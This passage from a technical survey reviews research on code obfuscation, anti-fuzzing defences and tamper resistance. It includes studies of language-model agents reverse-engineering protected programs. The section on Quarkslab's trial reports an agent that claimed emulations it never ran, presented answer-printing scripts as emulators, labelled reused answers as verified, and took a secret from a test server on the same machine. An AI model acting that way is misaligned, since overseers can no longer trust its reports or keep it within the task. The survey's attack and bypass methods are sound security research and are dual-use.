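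Their best model was over 90% accurate for 80% of the programs. This is evidence that researchers can predict a protection's strength against a well-defined attack. But the model was trained on small programs that KLEE had solved, and it can't predict how quickly a person would find a way around the protection.

Many researchers don't measure the strength of their obfuscation. In the survey by De Sutter and colleagues, 248 papers described implementations of obfuscation for software other than malware. Of these, 79% reported overhead in size, speed or similar terms, but only 39% reported potency and 16% resilience. More than a third reported no measurement of strength, and 54% reported no test of their own protection against any analysis method. Overhead is much easier to measure, since a researcher only has to run the program and time it.

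The test programs are often unrealistic as well. Among papers on ordinary software that used test programs, 52% included toy programs, usually a single small function for sorting, hashing or arithmetic. Toy programs can be reasonable for testing MBA expressions, which an attacker can study in isolation, but they are a poor test of virtualization in a large product. About a quarter of all the surveyed papers applied only one protection, while commercial vendors recommend combining several.

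Independent evidence about commercial products is especially scarce, in part because some vendors' licences forbid researchers to evaluate the tools and publish the results. Buyers usually can't check claims that a product is strong. De Sutter and colleagues recommend that researchers use real attack tools on layered protections, and also test how an attacker who knows about a new method would most obviously respond to it.

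### Experiments with human attackers

Automated tools cover only part of an attack, so some researchers have watched people attack programs. Mariano Ceccato and several colleagues ran some of the best-known experiments, including a 2014 study in which 74 participants, 52 of them bachelor's or master's students, worked on a car-racing game and a chat client written in Java. Some received unprotected decompiled code, and others received code with either renamed identifiers or opaque predicates. The sessions lasted up to four hours.

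Renaming hindered the participants' attacks more than opaque predicates did, even though it is the simpler technique. This is plausible because people reading decompiled code rely heavily on names to decide where to look. KLEE doesn't use names, so ranking protections by how well they hinder people can't replace ranking them by how well they hinder tools.

It is unclear how far results from students apply to serious attackers. Of the experiments that De Sutter and colleagues list, only three involved professional security experts, and only five papers describe tasks that lasted at least one working day. Two of those papers, published by Ceccato and colleagues in 2017 and 2019, overlap. In the 2017 study, six professionals spent up to 30 days attacking three real mobile applications with seven, eight and nine protections. The 2019 paper added the results of a public challenge with smaller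 programs.

These later studies examined the attackers' own reports to learn how they worked, so they don't show how many days any one protection added. The professionals extended their disassemblers with custom code to cope with the protections, which most laboratory tests don't do. Of the 63 surveyed papers that used the disassembler IDA Pro, only six extended or customized it beyond adding a standard program-comparison plug-in. An obfuscator that defeats IDA Pro as sold may therefore delay a professional only for as long as it takes to write the extension.

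## Making a program resist automated bug-finding

An attacker may need only one request that makes a request handler misbehave to exploit it, even without knowing its secrets or logic. Parsers are an obvious place to look because they process whatever an outsider sends. A crash on a malformed request is often the first sign of a memory error that the attacker can use to take control of the program.

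Attackers find such requests by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. *Fuzzification* (Jung, Hu et al., 2019) cites a survey of security experts in which fuzzing found 4.83 times as many bugs as static or manual analysis. Fuzzing also takes little effort to repeat on many targets. *AntiFuzz* (Güler, Aschermann et al., 2019) describes a two-day project that fuzzed 500 popular Linux packages, without hand-picking sample inputs, and crashed 29 of them. Both papers propose anti-fuzzing, which changes the shipped program to make fuzzing slow or misleading.

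### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Most modern fuzzers use coverage, a record of which parts of the program have run, to decide what to try next:

1. The fuzzer takes an input from a queue, which starts with a few samples, and changes it slightly.
2. It runs the program on the changed input and records which branches the program takes.
3. If the input reached a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the queue. Otherwise it discards the input.
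4. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the input for the attacker to study.

Güler and colleagues used a test program that crashes only on the input "crsh" and checks one character at a time. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, which would take 50 days to try at 1,000 runs per second. A coverage-guided fuzzer detects a new branch as soon as the first character is right, keeps that input and works on the next character. Trying every value in every position at each of the four stages takes at most 4,096 runs, or about four seconds.

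If the example handler compared the token K byte by byte in this way, a fuzzer could find all 16 bytes in at most 65,536 runs. Storing only a digest of K prevents this too.

AFL, whose design many other fuzzers follow, stores coverage in a 64-kilobyte table. Each branch maps to one entry, and some branches share an entry. A larger table would be more accurate but slower.

When a fuzzer has the source code, the compiler can add instructions that record coverage. *ROSA* (2025) explains that without the source code, AFL's successor AFL++ can run the program in an emulator, which is slower. Some fuzzers instead use the tracing features of Intel processors, at an estimated overhead of only 5–15%. Keeping the source code secret therefore slows a fuzzer much less than it once did.

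Ordinary obfuscation also does little to stop fuzzing, which doesn't require understanding the code. In tests by Jung and colleagues, obfuscation and packing tools made programs between 1.7 and 25 times slower, a slowdown that normal users would also suffer. Yet fuzzing an obfuscated program found almost as many paths per run as fuzzing the original. Güler and colleagues enabled as many of Tigress's transformations as they could, and all four tools they tried, including AFL and KLEE, still found the input "crsh".

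### Delays on malformed requests

Fuzzers send mostly malformed inputs and ordinary users mostly send valid ones, so a delay in the error-handling code affects fuzzers far more. In the example handler, the vendor could put one after the length check:

```
if length(request) > L:
    calculate for 250 ms
    refuse
```

Suppose a fuzzer runs the handler 1,000 times a second and 90% of its requests are too long. With a quarter-second delay on each overlong request, 1,000 requests take 226 seconds, or about four per second. A user who occasionally pastes in too much text waits an extra quarter of a second.

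This check is a poor place for the delay, because the attacker can soon discover L and set the fuzzer to keep its requests short. The delay would work better on syntax errors, which random changes keep producing.

With AntiFuzz, the developer marks the error-handling code by hand. Fuzzification finds rarely used code automatically by running the program on ordinary test inputs and counting how often each block runs. It first adds a 30-millisecond delay to the least-used 3% of blocks, then adjusts the delays to fit a slowdown limit the developer sets. On readelf, a tool that displays the contents of Linux program files, 30-millisecond delays slowed AFL more than 50-fold. An attacker could easily find and delete a call to a sleep function, so Fuzzification creates the delays with randomly generated arithmetic that reads and changes the program's own variables.

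Güler and colleagues warn against using such delays on public servers, because the delays make denial-of-service attacks much easier. If each overlong request triggers 250 milliseconds of calculation, four per second would keep a processor core fully busy. They recommend rate limits on public servers instead.

### False coverage, hidden crashes and harder equations

AntiFuzz also makes coverage useless as a guide. It hashes the input and uses the hash to choose which of thousands of fake functions to run. Changing a single bit changes the hash, so nearly every input seems to reach new code and the fuzzer keeps it. AntiFuzz also adds nested conditions that resemble real input-handling code, some easy to satisfy and some very hard.

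Fuzzification gives a function several interchangeable endings and uses the function's arguments to choose between them. A small change in the input then changes the recorded path but not the result. Fuzzification can also put up to 100,000 branches in one or two rarely used places. Once the fuzzer AFL reaches them, they fill more than 90% of the table it uses to record branches, so it treats most new branches as ones it has already seen. In a ten-hour test on readelf, AFL found over 1,200 paths when the table started empty but about 700 when it started 80% full.

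AntiFuzz hides crashes by installing its own handler for the operating system's crash signals, which turns a crash into a normal exit or a timeout. It also deliberately crashes the program at every start and then recovers, so a fuzzer that intercepts the signal before the handler does records a crash on every input.

*Chaff Bugs* (2018) proposes adding thousands of bugs that attackers can't exploit, so that they waste time on the crashes. Jung and colleagues object that these bugs can also crash the program for real users. Güler and colleagues add that a compiler update could make a supposedly harmless bug exploitable. This seems too risky for a handler that accepts requests from strangers.

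Some fuzzers, such as QSym, use symbolic execution to get past tests that random changes rarely satisfy. Both systems counter this by comparing hashes or checksums instead of the original values, which gives the solver much harder equations. AntiFuzz also encrypts each input and immediately decrypts it, which leaves the input unchanged but makes the equations larger. Hash comparisons only work for equality, so they suit the check on K but can't replace the test of whether a request is longer than L.

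### What the two evaluations found

Jung and colleagues measured coverage on eight real programs that read images, text patterns or program files. Güler and colleagues used eight tools from binutils, a collection that includes readelf. Both teams also used LAVA-M, four small programs into which other researchers had inserted bugs.

| | Fuzzification | AntiFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers in the coverage tests | AFL, HonggFuzz, QSym | AFL, HonggFuzz, QSym, VUzzer |
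| Length of each coverage test | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Drop in coverage | 70% fewer paths | typically 90–95% less code |
| Drop in LAVA-M bugs found | 67.5% | 100% |
| Extra running time | 3.7% | none measurable |
| Extra size | 62% on average | about 25 MB |

Fuzzification also reduced the number of crashes found in four of the real programs by 93%. If a fuzzer found crashes at a steady rate, it would need about 14 times as long to find the same number. In practice it would need longer, because new crashes become rarer as fuzzing continues.

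Both the protection and the overhead varied a lot between programs. For libjpeg, an image library, Fuzzification reduced the number of paths AFL found by only 13%, because the slowdown limit allowed only nine injected blocks. The office suite LibreOffice grew in size by less than 1%, but the LAVA-M programs became 16% slower on average, even with much shorter delays. A small request handler is more like the LAVA-M programs, but it runs for only a few microseconds, so its users would hardly notice a 16% slowdown.

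AntiFuzz's perfect score on LAVA-M is less impressive than it looks. On the "crsh" program, hiding crashes alone defeated every tool Güler and colleagues tested. A fuzzer can therefore trigger a bug without reporting it, and an attacker who undoes that one defence would see the crash. The coverage results are better evidence that fuzzers seldom reached the buggy code, but they have a similar weakness. HonggFuzz covered essentially nothing in the protected programs, probably because the deliberate crash stopped each run at the start.

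AntiFuzz's overhead figure may also be too low for a request handler, because it comes from benchmarks that read an input once and then compute for a long time. Güler and colleagues expect the encryption step to add significantly more overhead in programs that mostly process input, and recommend a weaker, faster cipher.

### Bypasses and improved versions

Neither research group claims its system would stop a determined person. Güler and colleagues assume an attacker who does no manual reverse engineering, and say an analyst could probably remove their prototype's protections fairly easily. They suggest adding ordinary obfuscation to make removal harder. Jung and colleagues also expect manual analysis to succeed eventually, though they think it would be slow and error-prone.

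Attackers can partly automate the removal of these protections. An attacker who controls the machine can modify the operating system so that a crash ends the program even if it has installed a crash handler. They can also compare traces of many runs to pick out the fake blocks. By 2024, researchers had used these methods to get past AntiFuzz's fake code and crash hiding, and to identify most of Fuzzification's fake blocks.

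Another response is to make the fuzzer more selective. *A Survey of Network Protocol Fuzzing* (2024) describes a 2020 proposal by Wang and others to favour inputs that reach sensitive memory operations, where serious bugs are more likely. The fuzzer then puts less effort into fake branches without such operations. But false coverage remains a problem. *Execution Divergence Graphs* (2026), which presents a new way to guide fuzzers through obfuscated programs, still describes input-dependent fake paths as traps, because even a small change to an input leads to new ones.

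Later defences have tried to reduce this overhead. In *No-Fuzz*, Zhou, Wang and Zhao argue that the 2019 tools make programs too large and require too much manual work. Their method places a run of harmless one-byte instructions before a function and makes each call to the function land at a random point in the run. A fuzzer that works without source code records each landing point as a new block, so a fake block takes one byte instead of about nine. Zhou and colleagues report 95% less storage overhead than earlier tools for the same reduction in branches.

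No-Fuzz also makes the program check whether it is being fuzzed. Recording coverage slows each jump between blocks, so the program times some of its own jumps and pauses for a second if they take too long. On a busy computer, about 0.1% of normal runs trigger the pause by mistake. The same rate would seem acceptable in a handler that made this check once per request.

A second test counts how often the program starts and can shut it down if it starts, for example, more than 60 times in a minute. This suits request handlers less well because a fuzzer can send many requests to a single running copy. The test could also shut down a command-line client that a customer's script legitimately starts very often.

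Vendors of phone software can also insert instructions that an emulator executes differently from a real phone. *Automatically Locating ARM Instructions Deviation between Real Devices and CPU Emulators* (2021) finds such instructions by comparing the emulator QEMU with real ARM processors. After the researchers inserted them into three libraries, 24 hours of fuzzing in the emulator did not increase coverage. An attacker could get around this by correcting the emulator or fuzzing on a real phone.

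### Friendly testers and the bug that remains

Anti-fuzzing leaves every bug in place and hinders outsiders who would report them. The usual reply is that the vendor can compile the program twice, ship the protected build, and fuzz the unprotected one at full speed. The vendor can also give the unprotected build to trusted researchers. It then has a good chance of finding each bug first.

This is a sound reply for a vendor that fuzzes its code thoroughly and releases fixes quickly. A vendor that does neither gains only a delay, and loses bug reports from researchers it doesn't know. Güler and colleagues accept part of the objection, and advise projects that have benefited from independent researchers to consider not using AntiFuzz. Deception can also waste the vendor's time. NCC Group's *Introduction to Anti-Fuzzing* recounts questions from at least three researchers who thought they had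 found a security flaw in a product's USB code, but had only triggered behaviour that the paper's author had put there on purpose.

The vendor also has to test the protected build, since that is the one customers run. *obfFuzz*, a study of fuzzing obfuscated software, notes that obfuscation can itself introduce bugs. The vendor's own defences will make that build harder to test.

Anti-fuzzing gives the vendor no head start if attackers have the source code. It would achieve almost nothing for Codex CLI, since anyone can compile an unprotected copy. It would do just as little for an open-source parsing library inside a closed product, because an attacker can identify the library and fuzz it separately. Anti-fuzzing is most useful for a private parser that the vendor ships to customers and also runs on its server. It slows down attackers who practise on the shipped copy, and the vendor can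 fix the server as soon as its own fuzzing finds a flaw.

### AI systems as bug-finders

The published tests of Fuzzification, AntiFuzz and No-Fuzz used conventional fuzzers and symbolic execution tools, so they do not measure how well these defences would work against an AI system looking for flaws in a closed-source program.

There is reason to expect these defences to do worse against a language model, which can read decompiled code and look for mistakes such as a missing length check. Delays, full coverage tables and hidden crashes do not affect that kind of search, because they act only while the program runs. Fake functions would give the model more to read, but they are designed to mislead coverage measurements, and the model might recognise them as irrelevant.

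A model that can operate tools could run a fuzzer itself. The defences would slow it at first, but it could look for the cause, remove the delays and restore the crash signals. This is the manual work that Güler and colleagues excluded from their attacker model. Anti-fuzzing deters attackers who fuzz hundreds of programs at once largely because a person would have to repeat that work for each program. If AI systems can do it cheaply, vendors will gain much less time than the 2019 results suggest. Vendors would still have an advantage because they can use the same systems on their own source code, but that advantage would depend on how quickly they find and fix bugs.

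## AI agents set to work on protected programs

Early in 2026, a customer told Quarkslab, a French security company that sells obfuscation tools, that language models had made obfuscation obsolete. Using its own tools and a language model, the customer had reverse-engineered one of its protected libraries and recovered the hidden strings. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the customer was partly right, though the results depend heavily on whether the model can run the protected code or only read it.

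### Models that only read code

Three researchers at Promon, a Norwegian company that also sells software protection, ran an early test. In *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025) took a 15-line C function that performs one of four short calculations, depending on its input. They protected it with Obfuscator-LLVM in four ways: junk branches behind opaque predicates, instruction substitution (which replaces simple arithmetic with longer equivalents), flattening, and all three together. They gave each model the disassembled machine code and graded how much human help it needed to recover the function. A grade of 0 means the model needed no help, 5 means its errors were too basic to correct, and a dash means it produced nothing useful.

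| Model | Released | Junk branches | Substitution | Flattening | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 4 | 4 | 1 | – |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | – | – | 1–2 | – |
| o1 pro mode | December 2024 | 3 | – | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5 | 5 | 1–2 | 5 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 4–5 | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1–2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
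| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The paper's abstract mentions seven models, but the results cover these eight. The abstract also ranks junk branches as the weakest protection and flattening as moderate. The grades suggest the opposite, since without help three models undid flattening and only one undid junk branches.

The mistakes were often elementary. GPT-4o's answer allowed that the product of two consecutive whole numbers could be odd, and so treated a branch that never runs as real. DeepSeek-R1 filled its answer with constants that appeared nowhere in the code, such as 0xDEADBEEF, a value programmers use as a placeholder.

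Newer models may already have passed the limit that Tkachenko and colleagues reported. Every model they tested failed on the combined protection, and they took this as a clear upper bound on current capabilities. Mohseni and colleagues later gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, code that was both flattened and full of opaque predicates. They scored each answer by how many edits would turn its control-flow diagram into the original's. With a prompt that guided it through the analysis step by step, GPT-5 scored 100% on code from both Tigress and Obfuscator-LLVM. With a plain request, it scored 82% and 84%. OpenAI's older o3, from April 2025, scored 71% and 74% even with the guided prompt.

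This was an easier test than Promon's. The models received C code or a compiler's intermediate code instead of machine code, and the protection did not include instruction substitution. The 12 programs were also textbook algorithms such as merge sort, which a model may recognise even with the names removed. When Mohseni and colleagues kept adding opaque branches to the three most complex programs, GPT-5's scores held steady up to 20 branches and fell below 80% at 40.

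Some wrong answers looked right. One function computed the height of a tree by taking the larger of two heights, but a model returned clean code that ran and added them instead. An attacker who relied on such an answer would misunderstand the program and see no sign of a problem.

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) presents a much larger benchmark, which applies many combinations of six transformations to 2,092 C and C++ programs to produce more than two million obfuscated versions. It tests nine older models, released between 2023 and the first half of 2025, on decompiler output. Skill at step-by-step reasoning mattered more than model size. At the heaviest level of obfuscation, DeepSeek-R1 preserved 63% of the original meaning, compared with 58% for a model trained specifically for deobfuscation and 55% for one trained for other kinds of binary analysis.

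The 63% is a similarity score, not the share of programs that DeepSeek-R1 recovered correctly. It compares features of the recovered code with features of the original, so code that gets one crucial check backwards could still score well. In the example handler, that might be the check of the request's length against L.

### Using protected code without cleaning it up

A competitor who wants to copy a function may need only a version that works in its own product, even if the code is unreadable. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, although they had authorized maintenance in mind. They asked seven models to translate protected C++, Go, Java and JavaScript functions into Python, then ran tests on the translations.

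GPT-4.1, from April 2025, passed on 92.9% of the unprotected functions and 90.0% of the protected ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B, from July 2025, did slightly better on the protected functions (90.5%) than on the unprotected ones (88.3%). The other five models, which date from August 2023 to January 2025, passed on 15% to 73% of the protected functions.

Asking each model to deobfuscate the code before translating it lowered the pass rate for six of the seven. In one Java example, the deobfuscated version stopped a loop one step early and skipped the last item in a list. GPT-4.1's pass rate fell by about three percentage points, and that of CodeLlama-70B, the weakest model, fell from 15.2% to 3.8%.

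These numbers are striking, but the protections were light. Two of the five renamed identifiers, one added dead branches, and one removed comments and spacing. The fifth, CodeCipher, changes the text to confuse language models, but on the Java functions it lowered the average pass rate by only three to six points more than the others did. The functions also came from a public set of 164 short programming problems, which the models may have seen in training. The study is good evidence that renaming no longer prevents copying, but it did not test stronger methods such as flattening or virtualization.

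Light obfuscation still makes code harder for smaller models to understand. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, asked four small open models from 2023 and 2024 true-or-false questions about what Java programs would output. Obfuscation lowered their accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points. When a function was named "binomialCoefficient", one model recalled the formula and gave the answer. Without the name, it still got the answer right, but had to trace the code line by line. Rong and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy without retraining by making a model give more weight to the statements that affect the output.

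### Agents with disassemblers and debuggers

An LLM agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop towards a goal. It can test a guess by running the program, which a model that only reads code cannot do. In February 2026, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues at Ricerca Security presented *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* at a workshop on binary analysis. The study tested three agents on 24 tasks from 15 hacking competitions held in 2025. Each task was a small Linux program that accepts one secret input, and the agent had to find that input. An attacker looking for the token K in the example handler faces the same problem, unless the handler stores only a digest of K.

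The agents were the newest available in December 2025:

- Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)
- Codex CLI, running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025)
- ChatGPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025), through its website

Claude Code and Codex CLI had a standard set of tools, including the decompiler Ghidra, a debugger, an emulator and angr. Each agent had up to three attempts at a task and stopped after its first success. The agents could use the internet, but the researchers excluded any run in which an agent opened a published solution.

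Of the 24 tasks, Claude Code solved 15 (63%), Codex CLI 14 (58%) and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro 19 (79%). Twenty-one of the tasks were solved by at least one agent. The two command-line agents took less than an hour on each task they solved, while ChatGPT took up to 253 minutes.

Nishizaka and colleagues sort protections into three kinds. Concealment blocks observation, for example by hiding code until it runs or by stopping when it detects a debugger. Complication makes the code harder to understand, as flattening and virtualization do. Misdirection plants false clues. Sorting their published results by the protection in each task gives these counts:

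| Protection in the task | Tasks | Claude Code | Codex CLI | ChatGPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Concealment only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Complication only | 11 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Misdirection only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complication and misdirection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Concealment and complication | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

One of the five tasks in the last row also used misdirection. Single protections stopped the agents only occasionally, while combinations stopped them most of the time. The sample is small, and the combined tasks were hard for people too: at most about 5% of competing teams solved each task whose solve rate is public. Still, the pattern supports the common advice to layer protections.

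Virtualization, one of the stronger methods in earlier tests, did poorly against the agents. Eight of the tasks ran their checks on a private instruction set, and agents solved six of these by writing a disassembler or emulator for it, which is tedious work for a person.

The researchers then removed the decompiler from Claude Code and Codex CLI and repeated all 24 tasks. Claude Code solved 17 instead of 15, and Codex CLI again solved 14. Only four tasks had a different outcome, and in three of them an agent succeeded only without the decompiler. The agents had up to three attempts per task, so some of the difference is probably chance. But in the logs, the agents mostly worked from the disassembled instructions and used the decompiler to navigate the program. One program did its calculations through C++ error handling, and the decompiler's tidy output hid the details that Claude Code needed.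 Obfuscation that works by confusing decompilers therefore gives a vendor little protection against these agents.

### How the agents failed

Two evaluators read the logs of the failed runs independently and found four recurring weaknesses.

*Training bias* is a tendency to expect familiar patterns. One task ran its check in WebAssembly, a standard portable code format, on an interpreter modified to scramble the meaning of each instruction. All three agents assumed the standard meanings and failed. Some human teams found the answer by comparing the interpreter with its public source code.

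*Over-trust in observations* means accepting a tool's output, or the agent's own earlier guess, as fact. In one program, the decompiler's output appeared to show a function checking the input, but that function never ran. In several runs, the agent analysed the function carefully and reported a false solution. Another program used one cipher with constants resembling those of two others. In many runs, the agent named the wrong cipher and tried to explain away the evidence against it.

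*Context limitation* means that an agent loses track of earlier findings during a long run. Concealment caused this indirectly, because each blocked attempt to observe the program added more output for the agent to track. One task was so hard to debug that every agent lost track of its findings and failed.

*Plan persistence* means continuing with a method that isn't working. On a program with heavily altered control flow, agents tried symbolic execution, which produced too many paths to explore, and in some runs they kept using it anyway.

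People have all these weaknesses too, and the agents had some strengths that people lacked. Every agent solved a task that only 2.1% of teams had solved. The task's code contained a hidden pipe-connecting puzzle, and the secret input was the puzzle's solution. The agents probably recognised the puzzle from their training. Many teams may have used AI themselves, so the solve rates do not cleanly measure human ability.

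The programs were also small, and each had a single answer that the agent could check by running the program. A request handler inside a large application is harder to search, and an attacker who wants to understand its filtering rules cannot check an answer this way.

### Running the decoder instead of reading it

Quarkslab published a trial in August 2026 that tested how AI agents recover strings hidden in programs. The agent was Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at first and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) in later sessions. It worked in a sandbox with the usual reverse-engineering tools, and its only instruction was to recover a program's hidden strings and write a script that does so. The agent could not simply run the programs, because they were built for ARM processors and the sandbox had an Intel-type processor.

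Quarkslab compiled two test programs several times, with protections ranging from none to its full set. The first program held three short strings. The second held six, each encrypted under a key that the program derived from a master key it contained. It printed a string only if the user supplied the right identifier.

The agent had 80 minutes because agents then needed about 45 minutes on average to recover strings from protected code. Quarkslab would have counted it as a win if the agent had run out of time, given up, or stopped at a wrong answer.

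When the code was flattened and full of disguised arithmetic and opaque predicates, the agent worked in nearly the same way every time. It disassembled the program, found the encrypted data and the routine that used it, copied that routine into Python, ran it and printed the result. If the routine was too tangled to copy, the agent ran the original code in an emulator. Quarkslab reports that the agent bypassed all the protections and was never seen defeating one.

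The example handler has the same weakness, because an attacker can run the routine that decodes its hidden instructions without understanding it.

Quarkslab's claim slightly overstates the strength of its protections. In one session, the agent extracted an expression full of disguised arithmetic and checked whether the result depended on the variable in it. It did not, so the agent reduced the expression to a constant and recovered the hidden string. The agent therefore deobfuscated one expression, even if it ignored the flattened code around it. For a vendor whose string leaks, it also matters little whether the attacker understood the code that protected it.

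### Invented accounts of the work

The agent's reports were often false, even when its answers were right. One workspace accidentally contained the list of strings that Quarkslab had used to build the test. The agent found the list, returned the correct strings, and described in detail an emulation that it had never run. In several sessions, it wrote scripts that it described as emulating the program, but they contained no emulator and only printed an answer. In some of these sessions, the agent had worked out the string another way. In others, it fell back on an answer that it labelled as verified, sometimes one from an earlier session.

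The agent also invented explanations for what it saw. Some of Quarkslab's protected programs contained checks for debuggers and emulators. These checks open files, test permissions and raise signals, as some malware does, and in different sessions the agent described the program as spyware or as software that takes orders from a remote attacker. In another session it mistook "sh2" in a file name, which stood for "string hider, version 2", for a reference to a 1990s processor and spent time looking for a way to decode that processor's instructions. Its reports sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

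An attacker therefore has to check every result, which is easy for a token and hard for a description of how a filter works. A study that counts correct answers without reading the logs may credit an agent with breaking a protection when the agent found the answer elsewhere. Nishizaka and colleagues reduced this risk by auditing their logs. Quarkslab gives no count of runs, successes or failures, so its trial is better evidence of how agents behave than of how often they succeed.

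### Newer models and larger programs

The newest results come from *ReverseEngBench* (2026), a benchmark that the testing company Vals AI published in August with academic partners. Specialists spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 new programs so that no model could have seen them in training. The programs average about 17,000 lines. The specialists also wrote more than ten protections, over half of which have no public version. The programs and protections are combined into 262 test cases with six tasks each. The agents had Ghidra, angr, a debugger and other standard tools.

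Programs that handle network protocols are the closest to a request handler, because their main job is to parse what others send. The five models, all from 2026, did as follows on them:

| Model | Average tasks completed, out of 6 | Cases fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.42 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.00 | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.42 | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.48 | 0% |

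Most other kinds of program were harder. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 44% of the file-compression cases, 8% of the malware cases and none of the games. Only device firmware was easier, at 83%, but it had just six cases. Vals AI reports that protection roughly halved success rates across the benchmark.

Such results go out of date quickly. In the table, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved six times as many protocol cases as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the same benchmark under a new name, still listed only these five models on 1 September. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which probably score higher.

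### Does obfuscation still raise the cost of an attack?

Quarkslab concludes that obfuscation still multiplies the effort an attack takes, and that AI mainly lets attackers get more done, because agents can work in parallel and overnight. Its customer thought agents make the extra effort too small to matter. Quarkslab and Promon both have a commercial interest in Quarkslab's conclusion, though Quarkslab also published results that weaken its case, such as the 45-minute average.

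Vals AI lists the score and cost of individual benchmark runs by one agent. It doesn't name the model, but the agent's protocol scores match GPT-5.6 Sol's averages if the six runs missing from the list count as failures. The protocol programs exist in four languages. With the programs optimized and without names, as vendors normally ship software, the agent completed every task on all four unprotected versions, at an average cost of about $26. It completed every task on only 11 of the 32 protected versions. The 26 protected runs on the list cost about $48 each, or $1,245 in total. Dividing that total by 11 gives a rough estimate of $113 for each complete success.

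Protection therefore multiplied the cost of success by at least four. That supports Quarkslab, but the cost was still low. A specialist would charge more than $113 for a day's work, and the professionals who attacked mobile applications in the 2017 study had up to 30 days. If a vendor's secret is worth thousands of dollars to a competitor, a fourfold increase on $26 will not deter the competitor.

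Results also varied widely between targets, which the average doesn't show. The agent fully solved seven of the eight protected programs written in Go, but only four of the 24 in C, C++ and Rust. Spending more on a difficult target didn't help, since the most expensive runs were mostly on protected programs that the agent never solved. On those programs, the protection stopped this agent altogether rather than just raising the cost of an attack. The six tasks with combined protections in the competition study suggest the same. A vendor can't count on this lasting, because a newer model may solve programs that this one couldn't.

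If every copy of the handler contains the same token, the attacker pays $113 once. If the vendor protects each customer's copy differently, the attacker may have to pay about $113 for each copy, which would make bypassing a $20 subscription pointless. Running a thousand agents at once would save time, but the attacker would still have to pay for each one.

The safety of a secret that expires depends on how long an attack takes. A filter that changed every week used to be fairly safe from an analyst who needed a month to break it, but it is much less safe from an agent that needs 45 minutes.

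### Defences aimed at agents

Nishizaka and colleagues recommend making the agent's observations fail repeatedly instead of adding many small obstacles. They also recommend departing from standards in ways that force the agent to look for outside information, as the scrambled WebAssembly interpreter did. They expect little from measures that only confuse decompilers.

Quarkslab's advice has one central rule: the secret should depend on something that the attacker's environment can't reproduce, and every failure should look like success. An ordinary check makes its result obvious:

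```
ordinary:  if running in an emulator: stop
better:    key = key ⊕ (result of the emulator check)
           text = decode(hidden instructions, key)
```

An agent that finds the test in the first version can delete it, but the second version has no branch to delete. Under emulation the key is wrong, so decoding fails, and nothing in the nearby code explains why. Quarkslab recommends hiding many small, varied checks like this throughout the code so that no single bypass defeats them all. It also advises against ever crashing, because an attacker can use a crash to locate the check. The program should instead return a plausible wrong answer.

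The last part of the rule works best when the attacker can neither recognise the right answer nor test it. A wrong 128-bit token looks just like the right one, but the attacker can test it by submitting it to the handler. A wrong key turns the hidden instructions into gibberish, which any agent would notice, so the vendor would have to write convincing false instructions and arrange for the wrong key to produce them.

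Silent failures can also hurt customers. If a check mistakes an unusual phone for an emulator, the handler will give its model the wrong instructions, and neither the user nor the vendor's support staff will see an error. The disguised checks can also make a program look malicious. Quarkslab's agent mistook a protected program for spyware, and a customer that uses agents to vet software before installing it might reject the product for the same reason.

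Attackers can partly correct the weaknesses that misdirection exploits. They can tell the agent to verify each conclusion by running the program, or start several agents and compare their answers. Mohseni and colleagues found that models removed more opaque predicates when the prompt included examples of common ones. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro also solved the task with the misleading cipher constants, though it took 135 minutes. Misdirection will probably work for longer if vendors keep changing it.

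Vendors can use AI to produce those changes. Elastic, another security company, tested a model on programs protected with Tigress. It then had an AI-driven process write, test and improve new obfuscations until some worked against the model. The work covered only defences against static analysis, so the results don't show whether these obfuscations would stop an agent that runs the code.

Quarkslab admits that its goal, hiding strings in a program that works without a server, was unfair to the defender from the start. It calls any program that contains everything needed to produce its own secrets "broken by design". In a separate experiment, Quarkslab instead gave the agent an Android app that had to prove its identity to a server. The agent recorded valid messages and resent them, but the server rejected them because they had expired, and making new ones required information that only the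 server had. The agent succeeded only after it noticed that the test server was running on the same computer and read the secret from there.

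## Detecting tampering: self-checking code and secure hardware

Obfuscation may hide the example handler's token check, but it does not stop anyone who finds the check from changing it. Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji (2005), in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, distinguish obfuscation from tamper resistance. Obfuscation mainly makes a program harder to understand, and an obfuscated program generally can't detect changes to its own code. Tamper resistance is meant to make the program detect such changes and react to them.

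### Guards that check the code and one another

A program may do a long calculation to check a serial number and then act on the result with a single branch instruction. An attacker who overwrites that instruction defeats the whole check. Chang and Atallah (2001), in *Protecting Software Code By Guards*, proposed removing this single point of failure by spreading many small routines, called guards, throughout the program.

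A checksum guard adds up the contents of a region of code in memory and compares the sum with a value the vendor calculated in advance. If the two differ, the guard can record the event, stop the program or make it crash later, when the cause is harder to trace. A repair guard overwrites a region of code with a clean copy before that region runs.

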